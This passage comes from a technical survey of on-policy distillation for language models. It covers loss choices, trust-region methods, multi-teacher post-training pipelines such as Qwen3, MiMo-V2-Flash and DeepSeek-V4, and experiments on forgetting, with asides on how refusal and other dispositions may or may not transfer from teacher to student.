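The teacher rarely repeated itself when it answered from the original prompt. But when Zhang and colleagues had it continue the student's text from around the point where repetition began, it often repeated itself too. The two models' predictions agreed at those prefixes, so the teacher's scores did not penalize the repetition. Using the same end token for both models, or leaving end tokens out of the loss, prevented the collapse.

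The mismatch also affected the rest of the response. All positions share the same weights, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. When Zhang and colleagues updated the student on a single position, the probability of the token there almost always moved in the direction of its score, but when they updated on many positions at once, as in real training, this happened only about half the time. In one sample of 200 positions, the student's end token had a score of −22.5, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. That token accounted for 32% of the total influence of positions on one another.

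Zhang and colleagues propose using forward KL at prefixes where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens, and the sampled-token score elsewhere. Across three student sizes, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 in programming, compared with ordinary on-policy distillation. Each training step took at most 7% longer.

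The collapse requires an unusually severe mismatch, with the teacher almost certain of a token that the response needs but the student cannot produce. When that token is the end token, the problem is easy to spot and fix. A refusal phrase that the student never uses could cause a milder version of the problem, because training would suppress the student's usual opening without teaching it the teacher's opening.

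### Trusting the teacher only where the models agree

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, make the decision separately for each token the student writes. Their program trusts the teacher's score on token v with probability

$$\text{trust}(v)=\min\!\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},\,1\right)$$

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the teacher gives the token at least as much probability as the student did, the program always trusts the score. If the student gave it 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the program trusts the score one time in eight. The rule comes from speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them.

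For each student-written token, the program does one of two things:

1. If it trusts the score, it uses the ordinary sampled-token score, as in plain on-policy distillation.
2. If it does not, it ignores that score and applies forward KL over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at the same prefix. This pushes the student towards what the teacher would have written there.

The method also changes the prefixes. Early in training, the teacher writes the beginning of a response and the student continues it. The maximum length of the teacher's part shrinks to zero as training proceeds, so the student eventually writes the whole response.

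The effect on dispositions depends on the student's fault. For students A and B in the household-chemicals example from the section on divergences, the trust rule without the teacher-written beginnings gives these average pushes on the logits:

| Student's fault | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push under reverse KL | Push with the trust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rarely answers safely | 0.39 | 0.01 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
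| B complies too often | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.66 | −0.13 |

The trust rule is better at restoring a behaviour that the student has lost, because forward KL can raise the probability of tokens the student seldom writes. But it is worse at suppressing a behaviour that the teacher rejects. The program marks B's harmful compliance as untrusted 96% of the time, because it has no way to distinguish a very low teacher probability that reflects sound judgement from one caused by an unfamiliar prefix.

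Xing and colleagues tested the method on R1-Distill-1.5B with a mathematics teacher. The averages on three competition tests were:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.8% |
| Ignoring scores below a fixed threshold | 47.7% |
| Trust rule, with forward KL elsewhere | 49.0% |
| The same, with teacher-written beginnings | 49.9% |

The last figure may be 49.4%, because the paper gives two different scores for one of the tests. Forward KL was useful as a fallback here, but using it over the 64 tokens at every position, with no trust rule, brought the average down to 1.4%. Xing and colleagues attribute this collapse to the short list of tokens, although Zhang and colleagues used an even shorter list at every position without a comparable collapse.

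When the same student learned mathematics, code and science together from another teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation lowered its average score on five tests from 34.7% to 33.0%, while the trust-region method raised it to 37.6%.

One experiment with a Qwen student and teacher also measured instruction following. The student's score on the IFBench test rose from 26.2% to 37.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation and to 42.2% with the trust-region method, while the teacher scored 62.9%. The training prompts covered only mathematics, code and science, so the student seems to have learned some of the teacher's instruction following from unrelated prompts. But the test measures skill as well as habit, so better reasoning could also have raised the score.

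### Long responses and conversations

The longer a student's output gets, the less it may resemble what the teacher would have written. *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* (Jiang, 2026) describes this as moving the old problem of imitation learning from the student to the teacher, which now has to score unfamiliar prefixes.

Li and colleagues measured how quickly a teacher loses its advantage as the student's text gets longer. They took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over later has less of the solution left to change. The longest responses may also include many in which the student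 was already stuck.

They also trained students with six maximum response lengths, from 500 to 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. Training became unstable late in the runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the end of its responses and then progressively earlier. This may be one reason students can learn as much from shortened rollouts as from full ones, as described in the previous section.

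*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found a slight opposite trend, with the teacher's signal pointing towards success more often later in a response. The responses in its main experiments were much shorter, some only about 200 tokens, and their opening words tended to be formulaic. The two results are compatible if the scores become more reliable once the reasoning starts and less reliable after thousands of tokens.

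According to Jiang, even a perfect teacher would have trouble teaching a student to recover from mistakes. Suppose the student has made a mistake and the teacher would write "Wait" next. The loss can make "Wait" more likely at that point, but the rollout continues with the student's original, mistaken text, so the teacher never scores what should come after "Wait". Similarly, training might teach a student to interrupt a harmful answer with "However" without teaching it the refusal that should follow.

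The problem is less serious when the student writes fresh rollouts at every step. Once the student starts writing "Wait", the teacher can score the attempted correction. At first, the quality of that correction still depends on the student's ability. Jiang and co-workers propose having the teacher rewrite the student's failed response, keeping the useful parts, and training the student on the corrected version. This requires extra generation and brings back some teacher-written text.

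Multi-turn conversations and tool-using agents add another source of drift, because the student's earlier choices also affect what users and tools send back. If each turn has a 5% chance of containing a choice the teacher would almost never make, 40% of ten-turn conversations and 64% of twenty-turn ones contain at least one. Li and colleagues suspect that on-policy distillation may not extend cleanly to such settings, but they tested only single responses to mathematics problems.

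When distillation is used to train dispositions, a teacher may score the student's tenth turn by how naturally it follows from a promise the student made in the second. Shorter training conversations would avoid many of these cases. But the student would then get no training on some dispositions that appear only in later turns, such as holding to a refusal under repeated pressure.

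## On-policy distillation in post-training pipelines since 2025

Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems and refuses some requests. Since 2025, several developers have described pipelines with a stage of on-policy distillation. They use it to train small models from a large one, to combine specialised versions of one model, or to restore abilities that later training damaged.

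### Large models teaching small ones: Qwen3

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba describes two routes through post-training. Its largest models went through four stages:

1. SFT on long worked solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT that added a mode in which the model answers without reasoning first.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions.

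Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped these four stages and learned from the large models instead. They began with SFT on the teachers' responses. Each small model then wrote its own responses, and training brought its logits closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B by minimizing KL divergence. Qwen's developers do not state the direction of the divergence. They estimate that this training took a tenth as many GPU hours as the four stages.

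They also compared reinforcement learning directly with on-policy distillation. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the SFT phase, and both used only mathematics and programming prompts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT phase only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | Not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
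| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Distillation did better on all four tests with a tenth of the computation. But the teacher had already been through all four stages, and the 1,800 hours apparently don't include that computation. A company without a better model to learn from has to count it too, unless it needs the large model anyway.

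Qwen's developers also measured the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. They conclude that distillation expands what the student can explore. But each test has 30 questions, so each gain is one more question solved.

The comparison also does not include further SFT on teacher-written text. It therefore shows that a teacher's scores can be more useful than a reward for correct answers, but not whether the student benefited from training on its own text rather than the teacher's.

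### What the cost estimates include

When Thinking Machines reproduced Qwen's result, it supplied the missing SFT comparison by extrapolation. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts, and on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% (see the section on the training loop). During SFT, accuracy had risen roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Thinking Machines extended that trend to estimate that SFT would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts, but did not train a model on that many.

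The costs of going from 60% to 70%, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), are:

| Route | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

If someone has already published the teacher's responses, SFT requires only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, which is 9 times the total for on-policy distillation. If the developer also has to generate the responses with the teacher, SFT requires 30 times as many operations as on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines puts the first ratio closer to 18 when measured in GPU hours, because scoring can be split across many processors.

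The figures for SFT are four times the compute used for the first 400,000 prompts, so they evidently cover only the other 1.6 million. Both approaches need the first 400,000 as well, and including them reduces the saving from 9 times to about 3.4 times, and from 30 times to about 4.4 times.

The two routes also used different teachers. The SFT responses came from QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model. The on-policy teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the planned Qwen3-32B, although Thinking Machines calculated the compute as if it had used the larger model. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student's base model, so the student could in principle reproduce it exactly. Some of the advantage of on-policy distillation may therefore come from a better-matched teacher. SFT can also score well above 70% with better teacher responses. Thinking Machines mentions an 8-billion-parameter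 Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on responses from its R1 model and that scores 86% on the same test, though DeepSeek has not published how many prompts it used.

Qwen reported the reinforcement-learning figure in the comparison, from a run with a similar starting point. Thinking Machines judged that this run took about as much compute as the extrapolated SFT run would.

### Copying what reinforcement learning has found

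In its other mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using as the teacher the student's own base model after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach the teacher's accuracy, and distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation overall, because it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches.

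Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for strategies that succeed. The student needs to learn only the strategy that the search found. Someone still has to train the teacher first, so distillation saves no computation if the developer wants only one model. It is useful when the developer can reuse the teacher's training, either for several students or by combining several teachers into one model.

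Thinking Machines then repeated the distillation with a single prompt, which asked for the limit of an algebraic expression. The student trained on 5,120 of its own attempts at this problem and came close to the teacher's accuracy on AIME 2024. It must have learned mostly a general way of reasoning, because one limit calculation has little in common with most competition problems. If the same is true of dispositions, training on a narrow set of prompts might transfer broad habits from teacher to student. But the teacher and student had the same starting weights, and both the training and the test were in mathematics.

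### Combining specialists: MiMo-V2-Flash

Training one model for many purposes often improves some abilities while weakening others. The last two stages of Qwen's pipeline made Qwen3-32B better at following instructions but lowered its AIME 2024 score from 83.8% to 81.4%, a drop that Qwen's developers chose to accept.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), Xiaomi's method for avoiding this trade-off. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, with 15 billion active for each token. Post-training starts with SFT on millions of examples. Xiaomi then uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, including search, programming, mathematics and safety. In the last stage, the student writes a response to each prompt, and the specialist for that prompt's domain scores the response.

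The advantage of each token is the sampled-token score plus, by default, a reward for the whole response:

$$A_t = \ln\frac{p_{\text{domain}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{reward}}$$

Here α sets the weight of the reward. The loss leaves out tokens whose probability under the student differs greatly between Xiaomi's text-generation program and its training program. Such differences can occur even when both programs run the same model.

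Xiaomi compares the student before and after this stage with the best teacher for each of twelve tests. Six of them show the range of outcomes:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
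| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

On ten of the twelve tests, the student finished above its best teacher or less than a point below it. The clearest failure was BrowseComp, where the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. It got worse at creative writing, where no teacher had been better than the initial student. The added reward makes the gains hard to attribute. If Xiaomi used its default setting for these results, the reward could explain why the student sometimes overtook its teacher.

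### Is student-written text necessary?

Developers have other ways to combine specialists. *MOPD* (2026) tests the method against four of them on Qwen3-30B-A3B:

- **Mixed reinforcement learning** trains one model on prompts and rewards from all domains together.
- **Cascade reinforcement learning** trains one model on the domains in turn.
- **Off-policy fine-tuning** trains the student on text written by the specialists.
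- **Parameter merging** combines the specialists' weights directly, without further training.

MOPD closed 91–95% of the gap between the student and its teachers in every domain. Its overall normalised score was 5.5 points higher than the next-best method's. The sampled-token score and a top-k loss worked about equally well. Stable training depended heavily on teachers that shared the student's origin, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning.

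Training on student-written text does not have such a clear advantage in every comparison. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD and weight merging recovered most of the gains. In its own work with five specialists in text and images, merging alone closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and the teachers. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 65.4 with off-policy SFT and 65.7 with on-policy distillation on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The on-policy distillation used Jensen–Shannon divergence as its loss, which the developers found more stable than reverse KL.

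The size of the advantage seems to depend on how much effort researchers put into the alternatives. MOPD's inventors reported the largest lead, and they had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals.

### Earlier versions of the student as teachers

A teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. The Chinese company Z.ai trained the model in *GLM-5* (2026) through successive stages of reinforcement learning, each of which can erode what the model learned before. The final stage is on-policy distillation. The teachers are the finished models from the earlier stages, and the prompts come from those teachers' training data.

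Z.ai's loss also uses the sampled-token score as the advantage. This simplifies the training program because the teacher can score each response on its own, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs a large group of responses to each prompt to judge each one against the others. Z.ai describes the stage as a quick way to recover lost skills. Thinking Machines used an earlier version of a model as the teacher to restore its instruction following, as the next section explains.

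Recovering earlier dispositions in this way could help or harm a model. An earlier teacher that reliably refused harmful requests could restore that habit after training on programming had weakened it. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, distillation from a model's earlier version undid the gains of reinforcement learning. An earlier teacher could similarly bring back a fault, such as flattery, that later training had removed.

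*DeepSeek-V4* uses specialists much as Xiaomi does. DeepSeek ended post-training of its previous model with mixed reinforcement learning. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, each trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own domain. The loss is a weighted sum of full-vocabulary reverse KLs, one for each teacher. According to DeepSeek, this avoids the drop in performance that often follows weight merging or mixed reinforcement learning.

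DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long responses. The final model has to offer all three levels, so it must learn a different typical response length for each and choose between them according to the prompt.

Later in 2026, other developers adopted similar designs. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI and emphasises reinforcement learning in general, agentic and programming tasks at several levels of effort. According to Diogenes / Oratis's notes on the technical report, Moonshot trained nine experts, one for each combination of domain and effort, and then combined them with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter student with twelve specialist teachers. The training objective is full-vocabulary reverse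 KL with no added reward, and the developers report that the student's entropy fell during training without collapsing.

*SAIL* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to train an agent for scientific work. The teacher sees everything the student saw, including tool outputs, but the loss covers only the tokens the student wrote. The formula puts the teacher's distribution first, which for KL divergence is the forward direction. Pipelines described as on-policy distillation can therefore use different divergences, and a result about dispositions from one may not hold for another.

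### When teachers disagree

*MOPD-Router* (2026) observes that most pipelines assign each prompt to one teacher according to the prompt's domain, which avoids conflicting scores for the same response. The developers of Solar Open 2 point out that this also keeps the computation for scoring from growing with the number of teachers, because only one teacher scores each response.

The choice of teacher for each request can decide which disposition the student learns. Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords. The safety teacher would refuse with probability 0.95 and the programming teacher with probability 0.10. If the pipeline classifies the request as programming, the student learns from the teacher that usually complies, and the safety teacher never scores the response. Training with one teacher also affects the student's behavior in the other teacher's domain, because every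 update changes the same weights.

A pipeline could instead have every teacher score every response. DeepSeek's formula would then define a compromise, although DeepSeek intends the student to learn from the relevant specialist for each task. With weights w_i that add up to 1, the sum of reverse KLs at one prefix is

$$\sum_i w_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_i)=\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{\prod_i p_i(v)^{w_i}}$$

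This is smallest when q(v) is proportional to the product in the denominator, a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. A weighted sum of forward KLs is smallest at their ordinary weighted average. With two equally weighted teachers that can only refuse or comply, the student's best probability of refusing is:

| Safety teacher refuses | Programming teacher refuses | Student under reverse KL | Student under forward KL |
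|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Under reverse KL, a teacher that is almost certain can nearly block a response the other teacher favours. This helps if the safety teacher is more certain, but in the last row the programming teacher's certainty almost eliminates refusal. Under forward KL, neither teacher can move the student far from the middle. Song and Zheng likewise note that averaging probabilities preserves a response that one specialist favours even if the others would hardly ever write it. Neither rule accounts for which teacher is right, and a teacher's certainty may reflect how long it trained rather than better judgement.

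Researchers have proposed several ways to handle such conflicts. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026), the assigned teacher remains the main one, but other teachers score the same prefixes. The method weights each token according to whether the teachers agree, and it restricts updates that would harm other domains. In principle, a safety teacher could then give the password-stealing program low scores even though the request is classified as programming.

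Song and Zheng describe another approach, Δ-MOPD, in which the student copies the change that training made to each teacher instead of the teacher's final probabilities. The two targets are identical if the teacher started from the same model as the student, and differ otherwise. In math experiments, copying the changes worked better when three teachers were used together, and the two methods did about equally well when the teachers were used in turn.

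Domains with longer responses can also have more influence on training. If a loss weights every token equally, a 10,000-token mathematics solution gets 200 times the weight of a 50-token refusal. Xiaomi's loss divides by the length of each response, which removes this imbalance. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* describes other methods that balance the domains' shares of tokens or train more on domains where the student is still far from its teacher.

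### Skills transfer better than facts

Even with one suitable teacher, a student may not pick up everything the teacher has learned. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) uses artificial tasks to separate skills from knowledge. One teacher had learned a new skill, another new facts, and a third both. Four student models each trained on 20,000 prompts, three times over.

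With the skill teacher, the share of the students' responses that were exactly right rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models. A student therefore does not need to produce complete correct responses at the start, as long as the teacher's scores can guide it to them token by token. With the fact teacher, the share never rose above about 30%, and the reverse KL leveled off above zero. The remaining disagreement was mostly at the digits that depended on a missing fact, where the teacher assigned high probability to the right digits and the student spread its probability over candidates it could not tell apart. The same limit appeared with the teacher that had learned both the skill and the facts.

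A disposition, like a skill, applies one rule to many prompts, so there is reason to expect it to transfer. But applying the rule can require facts. A student might learn from its teacher to refuse requests for dangerous chemical mixtures, yet still help with one because it does not know the mixture is dangerous.

### Dispositions in the developers' results

The pipeline results come from the developers' own tests, most of which measure mathematics, programming, search and general knowledge. Qwen's developers also tested the finished models on IFEval, which checks whether a response meets explicit requirements such as length or format, and on Arena-Hard, which estimates how well people would like the answers. With reasoning switched on, the scores were:

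| Model | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one of the teachers | 85.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 8.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter student matched the 32-billion-parameter teacher at following explicit instructions, but the smallest students fell far behind on both tests. The test results reflect both training phases, so they cannot show whether the students learned to follow instructions from the teachers' text or from the teachers' scores on the students' own text. The steep drop in results at smaller sizes also suggests that the tests depend heavily on ability.

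Qwen's developers also used a test that comes closer to measuring honesty. Their in-house CounterFactQA contains questions with false premises, which the model should recognise instead of inventing an answer. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 50.4 to 68.1 over the last two of its four training stages. The developers published scores only for this teacher, so the results do not show whether its students also learned to reject false premises.

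MiMo-V2-Flash would be the most direct test, because safety was one of the specialists' domains. For subjective qualities such as safety, Xiaomi had a language model grade responses against written criteria and used the grades as rewards. But none of the twelve tests in its comparison before and after distillation measures safety, and none of the other comparisons in this section measures refusal. To show that a safety specialist's habits reached the student, a developer would need to publish how often attacks succeed and how often each model refuses harmless requests, for the specialist and for the student before and after distillation. Training a second student on the specialist's responses with the same divergence would then show whether it matters if the text comes from the student or the specialist.

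## Student text against teacher text: accuracy and forgetting

The pipelines in the previous section changed the training text, the loss and often the teacher together, so their results cannot show how much the student-written text contributed. Piskorz and colleagues varied the text and the loss separately. They also tested the common claim that on-policy training reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities or behaviour during later training.

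### Changing one choice at a time

In the main experiments, the student was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the teachers were Llama models with 8 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the student must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with three given numbers. The researchers first trained a separate teacher on each task.

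For each task, the experiments combined two rollout sources (student or teacher), two divergences (forward or reverse KL) and two learning rates (1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵). The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Each of the eight settings used a full-vocabulary loss and was run three times with different random seeds.

Averaged over the tasks, the best setting with student-written text reached 72% and the best with teacher-written text reached 73%. The choice of divergence made a larger difference, with averages ranging from 71% to 73% for forward KL and from 35% to 72% for reverse KL.

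The medical questions show where reverse KL failed:

| Divergence and learning rate | Student-written text | Teacher-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, low | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Forward KL, high | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL, low | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Reverse KL, high | 59.3% | 46.0% |

Reverse KL with a low learning rate gave the best result on student-written text and the worst on teacher-written text, where it scored 5.7% on multiple-choice questions. Most responses in that setting probably gave no usable answer. Much of the low score is explained by the fact that reverse KL only weakly raises the probability of tokens the student rarely uses, and teacher-written text has many prefixes where the right continuation is such a token. The three runs in that setting also differed widely.

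The table also shows that forward KL was less stable on individual tasks than on average. On student-written text, medical accuracy was 11 points lower at the high learning rate, so gains on the other tasks must have offset most of that drop.

### The learning rate and forgetting

To measure forgetting, Piskorz and colleagues tested each student on seven unrelated benchmarks before and after training. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, programming, following instructions, emotional understanding, social bias and hate speech. The average score changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the low learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high one. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text made little difference to either result.

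With forward KL, students trained at the low learning rate learned the task as well as those trained at the high rate and lost almost no accuracy on other tasks, so learning the task did not require forgetting. In a finer comparison of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on teacher-written text forgot slightly less than those trained on their own text in nearly every pair.

The same pattern appeared in the weights. At the low learning rate, 85–90% of them moved by less than one millionth, compared with 52–60% at the high rate. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the size of the gradient probably matters so little here partly because of Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent size, so a gradient ten times larger does not move the weight ten times as far. The learning rate therefore largely determines how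 far the weights move, whichever text or divergence produced the gradient.

These averages are a coarse measure of dispositions. If one of the seven benchmarks fell by 9 points and the others did not change, the average would fall by only 1.3. At the high learning rate, students lost much of their ability to follow instructions, whatever the source of the training text. Their scores on common misconceptions and social bias mostly improved slightly. None of the seven benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

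Experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher gave similar results. At the high learning rate, text that favoured the student's habits led to more forgetting, although each setting was run only once.

### Between the student and the teacher

Student-written and teacher-written text are two points on a scale. Piskorz and colleagues built rollout sources along that scale, and beyond both ends, by combining the two models' probabilities for each token:

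$$\text{probability of } v \;\propto\; q(v)^{(1+a)/2}\; p(v)^{(1-a)/2}$$

Here q is the student's probability, p is the teacher's, and a sets the position on the scale. At a = 1 the student writes the text, at a = −1 the teacher does, and at a = 0 both count equally. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.8 while the teacher gives it 0.2. The first token's combined probability is then 0.5 at a = 0. It rises to 0.94 at a = 2, which exaggerates the student's preference, and falls to 0.06 at a = −2, which exaggerates the teacher's. The researchers also excluded tokens to which both models gave very low probabilities, since the formula could otherwise inflate those probabilities.

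With forward KL, the student solved more than 80% of the three-number Countdown puzzles wherever the text fell on the scale between student and teacher. At the low learning rate, accuracy varied by only 5.2 points across the scale. With reverse KL and the low learning rate, students did much better on text nearer the student end. At the high learning rate, reverse KL was unstable and training sometimes collapsed. Forgetting again depended far more on the learning rate than on the text's position on the scale.

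Students that reach equal accuracy can train very differently. When the Llama student learned science from its own text with forward KL, its responses became largely incoherent within 10 to 20 steps. The student and teacher then both spread their probability over nearly the whole vocabulary, so the divergence between them was small even though neither could predict the next token. The teacher's predictions were still informative near the start of each response. As the student learned those early tokens, it wrote better prefixes, which let the teacher guide it further into the response. After 50 steps, the student answered 37% of the science questions correctly when it sampled its more probable tokens, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it sampled from its unmodified probabilities, as in training.

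The divergence also affected how many different solutions a student could find. On the three-number puzzles, students trained on their own text with forward or reverse KL solved about the same share at the first attempt, but those trained with forward KL solved significantly more when given ten attempts. This agrees with the earlier result that reverse KL favours fewer alternatives.

### Harder puzzles and later reinforcement learning

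Student-written text had a clear advantage on harder puzzles. Piskorz and colleagues took students trained on puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four, without further training. Accuracy rose steadily as the training text moved from teacher-written to student-written. Students trained on text closer to their own scored 10–15% higher, under both divergences and with either one attempt or ten.

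The researchers then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, rewarding correct solutions. The best final results came from students trained on teacher-written text, with either forward KL at the low learning rate or reverse KL at the high one. These students had started near 0% on the harder puzzles and improved steadily. Students distilled with reverse KL at the low learning rate, which a developer might have expected to be the best starting point, improved quickly, but their rewards later collapsed, whether they had learned from student or teacher text.

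So the early advantage of student-written text did not reliably last. It would still matter to a developer who stops training after distillation, as in several of the pipelines in the previous section.

### Short answers and small students

The main experiments only weakly test the compounding-error argument, which predicts that student-written text helps most in long responses. The Llama teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, and the largest student had 1.5 billion parameters.

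Piskorz and colleagues therefore ran one experiment on mathematics problems, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. The student started at 53.1%, and its best scores ranged from 53.3% to 59.0% across settings. Student-written text with reverse KL at the low learning rate did best, which is consistent with the argument. But the researchers ran each setting only once and took the best of ten checkpoints' scores on the test itself, which favours settings with erratic results. The learning rate still determined how much the student forgot. Its average score on other tasks stayed near 41.4% at the low rate and fell to between 33.7% and 35.9% at the high one.

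The main findings held under two other changes. Scoring one sampled token instead of the full vocabulary gave the same pattern. Removing the usual limit on gradient size made reverse KL much worse, but forgetting still depended mostly on the learning rate.

### The case that student text preserves old behaviour

The opposing evidence comes mainly from comparisons of reinforcement learning with SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the older benchmarks, while SFT's gains came with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

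They found that the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. In the language-model experiments, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

An example shows how two equally accurate models can differ in this respect. Suppose that the original model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Two trained models both solve it 90% of the time:

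| | Method A | Method B | Wrong | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Keeps the original ratio of A to B | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Mostly uses B | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 1.23 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the result in the middle row, because it makes correct responses more likely in proportion to how often the model already writes them, and methods A and B earn the same reward. SFT on demonstrations that mostly use B produces the result in the last row, no matter how well the model could have used A.

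Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea with a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. The network could name any digit of the right parity, so many sets of answers were equally correct. They calculated which set was closest to the network's original predictions and used it as the target for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The student did not write its own training text during SFT in either test. Student-written text seems to help because it steers the model to a nearby solution, and text from another source can do the same.

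In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then measured how much performance fell on the other tasks. They also tested on two safety datasets, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Reinforcement learning caused no noticeable drop, while SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caused large drops.

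A student trained with SFT on correct responses it had written before training began still forgot more than one trained with reinforcement learning, for a similar gain. When the student instead wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot substantially less. Training text can therefore be somewhat out of date and still reduce forgetting, and generating it once per pass takes less compute than generating it at every step.

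Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, and illustrate it with bell curves in which one peak stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the model can form only one peak, it forgets less with forward KL, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak compared with 0.70 for reverse KL. If the model starts with two peaks, reverse KL moves one to the new task and leaves the other largely intact, while forward KL moves some probability out of the old peak and loses 0.12 of the overlap. But the forward KL runs used samples from the new task and the reverse KL runs used the model's own samples, so the illustration cannot show whether the 
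divergence or the source of the samples protects the old peak.

### When a model trains on its own samples

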